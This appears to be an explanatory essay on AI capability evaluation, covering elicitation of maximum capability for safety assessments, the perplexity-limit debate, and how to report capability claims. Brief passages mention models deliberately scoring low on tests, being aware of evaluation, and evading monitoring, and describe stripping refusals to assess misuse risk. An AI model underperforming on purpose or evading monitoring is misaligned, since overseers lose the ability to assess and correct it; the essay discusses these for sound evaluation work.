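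The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* assumed that outsiders might get around a model's refusals or steal its weights. Anthropic therefore committed to testing models without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, it would fine-tune them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for testing a version that almost never refuses, with the highest capability settings and the best available surrounding software. It called for further fine-tuning only when warranted, such as for a model whose weights OpenAI planned to release. The EU code lists fine-tuning among the techniques to use and asks developers to give suitable outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

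In its 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither their products nor the theft of their model weights will make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For the more serious thresholds, it expects the argument to cover stolen or modified weights. A score for the default assistant can't support that argument, because a skilled enough thief can remove the assistant.

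Removing refusals can damage a model, so the version without refusals may not score higher than the original. A tester can check for damage by giving both versions harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as repairing a flaw instead of exploiting it. If the version without refusals does worse on the harmless tasks, its score on the dangerous ones is probably too low. Fine-tuning on poor examples can also damage a model, as experiments with password-locked models showed.

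### What margin to add

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, set a numerical margin in effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Its tests were designed to flag a model with about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one, and Anthropic would repeat them at least every time effective compute grew fourfold. Suppose a dangerous model would need 60 units, which puts the warning point at 10. Tests at 4, 16 and 64 units would include one between the warning point and the danger level, at 16. With a threefold margin, the warning point would be 20, and none of these tests would fall between 20 and 60.

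By 2025, Anthropic allowed release under its ordinary protections if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not quantify the distance. Google DeepMind set an alert threshold for each early-warning test to flag models that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. OpenAI said it regarded any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use. The EU code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, other uncertainties, and improvements after the assessment. Developers following the code have to decide how large that margin should be.

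Anthropic now relies more on argument. In its 2026 policy, the company concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it recommends that developers make a strong case for safety instead. Developers can then use evidence that no single score contains. But Anthropic acknowledges that organisations may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge whether the arguments are adequate.

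A company needs numbers to support even a strong argument. In the invented case, the 14-point margin included about 6 points for sampling error and 8 for later improvements in elicitation. A reader can dispute either figure, but the second is weaker because it comes from a single earlier model. A more cautious company might use the largest rise it had seen across several models. There is also reason for a larger margin if the last method tried was still adding several points when the search ended.

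### How Anthropic applied this to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes a case where the company could not rule out an ability. In one experiment, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, and the group with the model scored 63%.

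This experiment measured uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what people can do without it. It was more relevant to misuse than a quiz given to the model alone would be, though the participants were few and wrote plans without carrying them out. Anthropic applied the stricter protections because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold.

In its later assessments, Anthropic weighs test results together with other evidence. The argument about sabotage in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers monitoring and the harm that known faults in the models' behaviour might cause. A model may also score low on purpose, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

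### How access changes the maximum

The relevant maximum also depends on how people can access the model. Suppose the company in the invented example sells its model only as a coding assistant, with hidden instructions and a filter on the output. Users can change little except their own messages. The testers should search for the prompts that score highest when run through the whole product, including the filter. That score may be well below the 31% they found without the filter, and it is valid only while the weights stay secure and the company keeps the filter. Under Anthropic's most serious threshold, developers must also consider employees, whose internal tools may be less restricted than the product.

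A programming interface, which lets outside software send requests to the model, gives users more control. They can typically write the system prompt, connect tools and send the same task thousands of times. Repetition helps attackers because they can often tell when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. An assessment of this kind of access should therefore count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds within the number an attacker could realistically make. Some providers also sell fine-tuning through the interface, in which case testers have to try that too. The provider can still watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model.

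With open weights, a user can download the model, remove its refusals and change its activations, and the developer can't take the file back. The assessment then starts from the fine-tuned version's 46% and adds a larger margin for methods not yet invented. OpenAI followed this reasoning before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and in breaking into computer systems. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas.

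The same model can therefore pass a safety assessment as a filtered product and fail it as a download, and the two results are consistent. A safety claim is incomplete without the form of access, just as a reported maximum is incomplete without the budget used to reach it.

### Objections to using the maximum

The highest score found can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because no search is complete. Even if 3,000 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 / 3,000, or one in a thousand. At that rate, a million attempts of the same kind would produce about a thousand successes. Attackers may also try kinds of prompt that the testers never thought of, and the calculation gives no limit for those.

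Using the default score would make this problem worse, because the search usually includes the default prompt. It is better to make the search resemble the attackers' efforts, add a margin, and repeat the tests when new methods appear. If the uncertainty is still too large, the company can assume that the model has the ability and protect it accordingly, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

Another objection is that the maximum overstates ordinary risk. Almost nobody who uses a coding assistant wants to attack anything, and most of those who do won't find the best prompt. An estimate of expected harm would have to include how many people try, how often they succeed and what damage they do. The maximum measures none of these, so the 46% in the example is not the probability that an attack will occur.

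But averaging over all users hides the few who matter for this decision. Once one of them finds a working prompt and publishes it, the others can use it without any skill at searching. The objection to using the high score is stronger when the model adds little to what attackers already have. If a team can solve 44% of the tasks with existing tools and 46% with the new model, the high score does not show that the model makes the team much more dangerous. Anthropic's standard, that people should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophe, calls for this kind of comparison. The result depends on the baseline, and for new weapons Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If each company instead compared its model with the latest rival, each increase in risk could look small while the total grew.

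The most practical objection to a thorough assessment is that it is expensive. It may need a special version of the model, several rounds of fine-tuning and experts to mark the results. The tests also become obsolete. In the title of a November 2026 report on their latest results, METR staff described the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure" as well as improving rapidly (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

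Testers can reduce the work by proceeding in stages. If the default assistant exceeds the threshold on a sound test, no search is necessary, because the maximum can't be lower than the default score. If a quick search on a version without refusals exceeds it, fine-tuning is unnecessary too. The more demanding methods matter most when the simpler ones leave the score somewhat below the threshold. A developer may also be able to cover several similar models with one analysis, which Anthropic's policy would allow. But a company can't reasonably skip the search because it takes too much work and then present the default score as evidence that the ability is absent.

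### Perplexity, a measure that uses no character

All these figures depend on someone choosing tasks, prompts and methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies also compare models by a quantity that needs no character and no marked answers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most methods of building AI harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of data. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it hasn't seen. For a text of N tokens, it is

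perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})] )

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average of their negative logarithms is 1.04, and exp(1.04) is 2.83, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. The average, 1.04, is called the log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, or the pretraining loss when it describes a model fresh from pre-training. Lower values are better.

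KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI measured its models on a collection of its internal source code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

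Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase.

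Perplexity is evidence about latent competence, because a model that predicts text well must have learned a lot about what the text describes. But it isn't any of the three quantities that people call capability. A model with lower perplexity may be better both at arithmetic and at imitating the student who never carries, and its perplexity doesn't indicate which character a user will get. Perplexity also leaves out anything a model achieves by reasoning before it answers, since OpenAI notes that such reasoning doesn't lower it.

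Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data, published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures he used, in which the score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines results from many benchmarks:

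| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. An assessment that aims to rule out an ability needs an upper bound on what the model can do, but Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates only a lower bound.

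The figures don't show whether the skills behind o3's extra 22 points over GPT-4o were already latent after pre-training. If reinforcement learning mostly elicited skills that pre-training had supplied, the models' similar losses accurately reflected similar latent competence, and GPT-4o's score understated what it could do. If reinforcement learning instead taught new skills, the models differed in competence despite their similar losses. For setting a limit, this makes little difference, because people could get the better performance from o3 in either case.

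Kaplan also objects that a company could make a model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns probability zero to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler change. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities that a company has obscured, in which case a limit on perplexity would still require elicitation.

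Even an honest company's numbers are hard to compare with another's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 200. If one company's software cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Measuring loss per character would remove the difference in this example. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the tokenizer problem and adds that training data differs too. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set.

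Kaplan also objects that if companies can't improve pre-training, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

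These objections are strongest against a limit on loss alone, which is not quite what Pachocki proposed. He had already acknowledged that his proposal neglects advances outside pre-training, that laboratories are difficult to compare, that perplexity is not closely tied to any practical test, and that its lowest possible value is unknown. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit because they think that even an incomplete one would slow progress, and that companies could add other measures later. But they also find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pre-trained model into a superhuman AI researcher, which a limit on perplexity would not prevent.

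Kaplan proposes instead to track a model's overall capability after all its training, test directly whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. Tracking overall capability would have detected the difference between GPT-4o and o3. However, a model's score on an index built from benchmarks depends on the prompts the testers used, so it may be closer to the model's default performance than to its maximum for any particular dangerous capability.

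A fall in perplexity is a good reason to repeat the search for dangerous abilities, because it suggests that prompts or further training could bring more out of the weights. But a company can't skip the search when perplexity stays flat. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pre-training scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved greatly.

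## Choosing the figure for public claims and model comparisons

A safety assessment compares a score with a threshold, and its readers will ask how the testers got the score. An advertisement or a headline usually gives no threshold, and its readers usually do not ask about the testing, so they assume the missing conditions. The claim "This product reads invoices" requires the product's default performance, along with its consistency. "Language models cannot read invoices" requires the elicited maximum for many models. "Model A reads invoices better than model B" requires the same figure for both models, and the right figure depends on what the reader wants to use the comparison for.

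### "This product does X"

Users expect a product to work every time, but a score of 97% doesn't show how close a model comes to doing so on a given task. The model might always fail the same 3% of tasks, or it might fail each task on 3% of attempts.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) separate these cases in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of one original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, with no system prompt and no tools, so the scores describe default assistants.

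To measure consistency, Kelly and colleagues calculate the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct. If all six are correct, the chance is 1. If five are, it is 5/15, or one in three, and if four are, it is only 1/15. Multiplying this chance across the four questions in a family gives the probability of 16 correct answers out of 16. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
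|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |

The five most consistent models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the family measure. The family score is lower partly because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole family, so 86% is not the chance that any particular answer is right. At its single-try score, GPT-6.2 Astra would have gotten all 16 right in only about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random. It got all 16 right in 92.4% of families because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

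Because of that concentration, asking GPT-6.2 Astra the same question four times raises the chance of at least one correct answer by only 0.1 points, so a user who retries after a wrong answer will usually get another wrong answer. Retrying helps much more often with GPT-6 Luna, but the user then has to work out which answer to believe.

What a user can fairly expect depends on how they will use the product. Someone who checks every answer needs the single-try score to estimate how many corrections they will have to make. If the product pays invoices unattended, the user needs to know how often it succeeds on every attempt in a series. If a job has 20 steps and each succeeds 97.8% of the time independently, the whole job succeeds only 64% of the time. Saying only that a product "reads invoices" suggests near-perfect reliability, so a seller whose product falls short of that should state its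 success rate.

The score must also come from the product as sold. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at its lowest reasoning setting, so a company that sells the low setting shouldn't advertise the score from the high one. If the product speaks as a character, the test should use that character, since invented personal details have lowered accuracy in other experiments. Refusals also count as failures because the customer gets no answer, even though a refusal is little evidence of the model's skill. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

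The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong at least once. It also doesn't show that people are perfectly consistent. Individuals got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four people solved, and nobody asked them to answer the variants or repeat the test. A seller should therefore measure consistency on the product's own tasks, and a buyer replacing human work should measure the people the same way.

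### "Language models cannot do X"

Results from a single prompt can be misleading. In one family of spatial puzzles in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. On the other three questions in the family, the models failed only 11 times in 324 runs. Someone who tested only the difficult variant would have seen models from three companies fail repeatedly and might have concluded that language models can't solve such puzzles.

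Saying that a model "cannot" do a task implies that no conditions exist under which it reliably succeeds. The claim that "language models cannot" do the task also covers models that were not tested, and readers may apply it to models released years later.

In *Frontier Lag* (posted May 2026, revised September 2026), Gringras and Salahshoor examined how far published research supports such general statements. They searched OpenAlex, a database of research papers, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" and found 112,303 matching papers published between January 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, with a sixth group for everything else. A DeepSeek model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers.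 Two people coded a sample by hand to check the model's extraction.

When a paper covered several models, the auditors counted the strongest. The most common strongest model was GPT-3.5 Turbo throughout 2023, GPT-4 from early 2024 to autumn 2025, and GPT-4o from then until early 2026. Of the 3,868 papers from 2026, 185 tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, though many of those named the model only as "ChatGPT", which the auditors usually treated as GPT-3.5.

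Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind these models were using the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available when the researchers ran their test. The median gap ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when the test took place. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a test date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

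The papers also left out much of what a reader would need to judge a failure. These are the shares of full texts that gave each detail, among those to which it applied:

| Detail | Papers that gave it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| When they ran the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| All the applicable settings, such as prompting, reasoning and tools | 1.2% |

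Many readers read only the abstract, where just 2.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was on. None of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers in the full-text count reported every setting. The reporting rate across all fields rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about AI or language models in general, and that the odds of this rose by 23% with each publication year. A clinician who reads that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" may be unable to tell that the researchers tested GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search.

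The audit doesn't show that these conclusions are wrong, because nobody repeated the tests with newer models or better settings. It also didn't find that negative papers were more out of date than positive ones. Adjusted for field, year and journal, the negative papers' models were 0.29 points closer to the best available, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Old models and missing settings therefore weaken both positive and negative general claims. But an old model's success still establishes that at least one model could do the task, whereas its failure is little evidence about current models.

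Much stronger evidence for "cannot" would come from a test with these features:

- The testers use the strongest current models from several developers, with reasoning on and any tools that users would have.
- They search for a good prompt for each model and try several kinds of method.
- They check that the wrong answers were attempts at the task, as the conditional analysis requires, rather than refusals or imitations of a weak character.
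- They include easier items on which the models succeed, to show that the images load properly and the marking works.

Suppose six models pass the easier items but read none of 200 badly faded invoices under any prompt. The testers can write that "none of the six strongest models we tried in November 2026 could read these invoices", and list the methods they used. This claim is less striking than "language models cannot read faded invoices", but it stays true even if a later model can read them.

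Some narrower claims need less searching. Harding and Sharadin point out that a customer-service program may offer users only a fixed menu of questions, which it turns into prompts. If the menu has 12 entries, a tester can run each one many times. The claim "this help desk can't change your delivery address" may then be well supported, even though the underlying model could do it elsewhere. A claim that a model can't do something can also rest on information the model lacks, such as the result of a World Cup played after its training ended.

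### "Model A is better than model B at X"

Testers comparing two models have to decide whether to give both the same prompt or find the best prompt for each. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, used identical prompts. Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of the benchmark's core tasks, and some prominent models had not been tested on any of the same tasks. Liang and colleagues raised that average to 96% by running 30 models under the same conditions, generally with the same five worked examples in the prompt.

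They gave two reasons for the choice. They wanted to evaluate the model rather than a system someone had built around it for one task, so they controlled how testers adapted each model. They also hoped simple, generic prompts would encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language without "model-specific incantations".

Harding and Sharadin reply that identical conditions can hold one model back more than another. Models differ in design and training, so it would be surprising if the same wording suited them all equally. They propose comparing models under the conditions in which each does best, as long as each is attempting the task and not just repeating information from the prompt. Liang and colleagues treat prompts as part of user behavior, but Harding and Sharadin think this changes the question from what the model can do to what its users can do with it.

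HELM's results support part of this objection. With one prompt format, an Anthropic model scored 67.3% on questions about a supplied passage, but that format cut the score of BLOOM, an open model, from about 60% to 8.5%. Another model, GLM, did best on all four tasks in this experiment when the prompt introduced it as an expert AI assistant. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that a model that does poorly in their tests may do well in other contexts.

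Sometimes one format suits every model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, the open model OPT scored from 30.2% to 79.1% depending on how testers presented the options. But all six models in that experiment did best with the same format, so testers could use it for all of them without putting any at a disadvantage.

Later studies found that the choice often affects rankings. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) compared two common prompt styles on two benchmarks and found that scores sometimes differed by more than 20%, and that the better style varied by model. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) added automatic prompt optimisation to HELM, which raised scores by 6% on average and changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning gave the largest improvement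 relative to the resources it used, and more elaborate optimisation added less. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) also found that optimised prompts changed which model a developer would choose. However, the study didn't repeat the optimisation to measure how much the results varied by chance, and it left out most recent reasoning models.

An invented example shows how a ranking can reverse. A company wants to sort customer complaints by topic. It spends the same amount searching for a prompt for each of two models, then tests the winning prompts and a plain request on 1,000 new complaints:

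| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 78% | 72% |
| Best prompt found for A | 81% | 70% |
| Best prompt found for B | 69% | 88% |

A leads by 6 points with the plain request, but B leads by 88% to 81% when each model gets a tailored prompt. Both differences are several times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The plain-request result shows which model will do better for staff who just type what they want, while the tailored-prompt result shows which model can do better with this much work on its prompt. A company that will build one fixed prompt into its software should choose B.

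Giving both models the same prompt can also favor one of them. If the tester had used A's best prompt for both, A would have led by 11 points, and if the tester had used B's, B would have led by 19. A shared prompt should come from the intended users, or at least from someone who didn't develop it on either model. For a chatbot, it is better to give both models the same large sample of real requests and compare their average scores.

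Comparing models with tailored prompts is fair only if both get the same prompt search. *One prompt is not enough* tested this on a public leaderboard for embedding models, where developers can supply their own prompts. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the ranking. Even an equal search leaves some doubt, since a longer one might have found a prompt with which A scored 90% on the complaints.

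It can be hard to say what counts as equal treatment. In *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Neon 92.4% to 85.8% on the family measure at the highest reasoning setting. At the setting both companies call "low", Gemini 4 Neon led 86.8% to 74.3%, but it used an average of 787 reasoning tokens per answer, while GPT-6.2 Astra used 14. The companies count tokens differently, so these numbers aren't exactly comparable, but such a large gap suggests that the models didn't do similar amounts of reasoning at "low". A buyer may do better to compare them at equal cost or equal waiting time.

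The same problem arises with characters. Given the same prompt, one model may take on the role more fully than another. Llama, for example, played Voldemort more fully than Claude did.

An unqualified public claim that "A is better than B at X" is unlikely to mislead anyone if A leads both on ordinary requests and after an equal prompt search for each model. If the two results disagree, the claim needs a condition, such as "with a plain request" or "after tuning the prompt for each".

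### A form for reporting a capability claim

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test models. They treat three items as essential: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper claims to measure (such as that of the best available models or of a cheaper tier), and whether reasoning was on. The checklist's separate specification instead makes the version and the test date essential, so the list isn't settled. VERSIO-AI also covers prompting and the number of runs, but it has no separate item for the best score found by a search or for methods nobody tried.

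The form below adds those, along with the character. It begins with the bearer of the claim, which is whatever the claim is about, such as the weights, one character or a whole product. It also has a line for marking. Carro and colleagues note that a model used for marking should ideally come from a different family than the model being tested, because models tend to give higher marks to answers from their own family. Heron 2, the model in this example, is invented.

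| Entry | Heron 2 |
|---|---|
| Claim | Heron 2 reads the total from photographs of printed invoices |
| Bearer of the claim | The model, version of 3 November 2026, through its programming interface. Not the Heron phone app |
| Test and marking | 500 English invoices, 10–14 November 2026. A program compared each answer with the correct total |
| Settings | Medium reasoning, no tools, the provider's default sampling |
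| Character and prompt | Default assistant, no system prompt: "What is the total due on this invoice?" |
| Default score | 91% on one try (95% interval: 89% to 93%) |
| Consistency | Right in all four runs on 84% of invoices, and wrong in all four on 5%. Five ordinary wordings scored 87% to 92% |
| Elicited maximum | 96% on one try (95% interval: 95% to 97%), on the same 500 invoices |
| Search set and budget | 14 instructions, 10 sets of worked examples and 6 characters, each tried on 300 other invoices, for 18 million tokens in all |
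| Winning prompt | Three worked examples, no character |
| Not tried | Fine-tuning, tools, high reasoning, automatic prompt search, handwriting, other languages |

The developer can use this form to say that Heron 2 gets the total right on 91% of printed English invoices at the first try. The developer can advertise 96% only for a product that includes the winning prompt. A customer who plans to pay invoices automatically should look at the consistency entry, because Heron 2 gets the total wrong on all four tries for one invoice in 20.

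The phone app needs a separate form from this one, because its hidden instructions may give Heron 2 a different character. A critic can't use this form to claim that Heron 2 is unable to read handwriting, because nobody tested that. To claim that Heron 2 is better than a rival, the developer would need a form for the rival based on the same 500 invoices and search budget.
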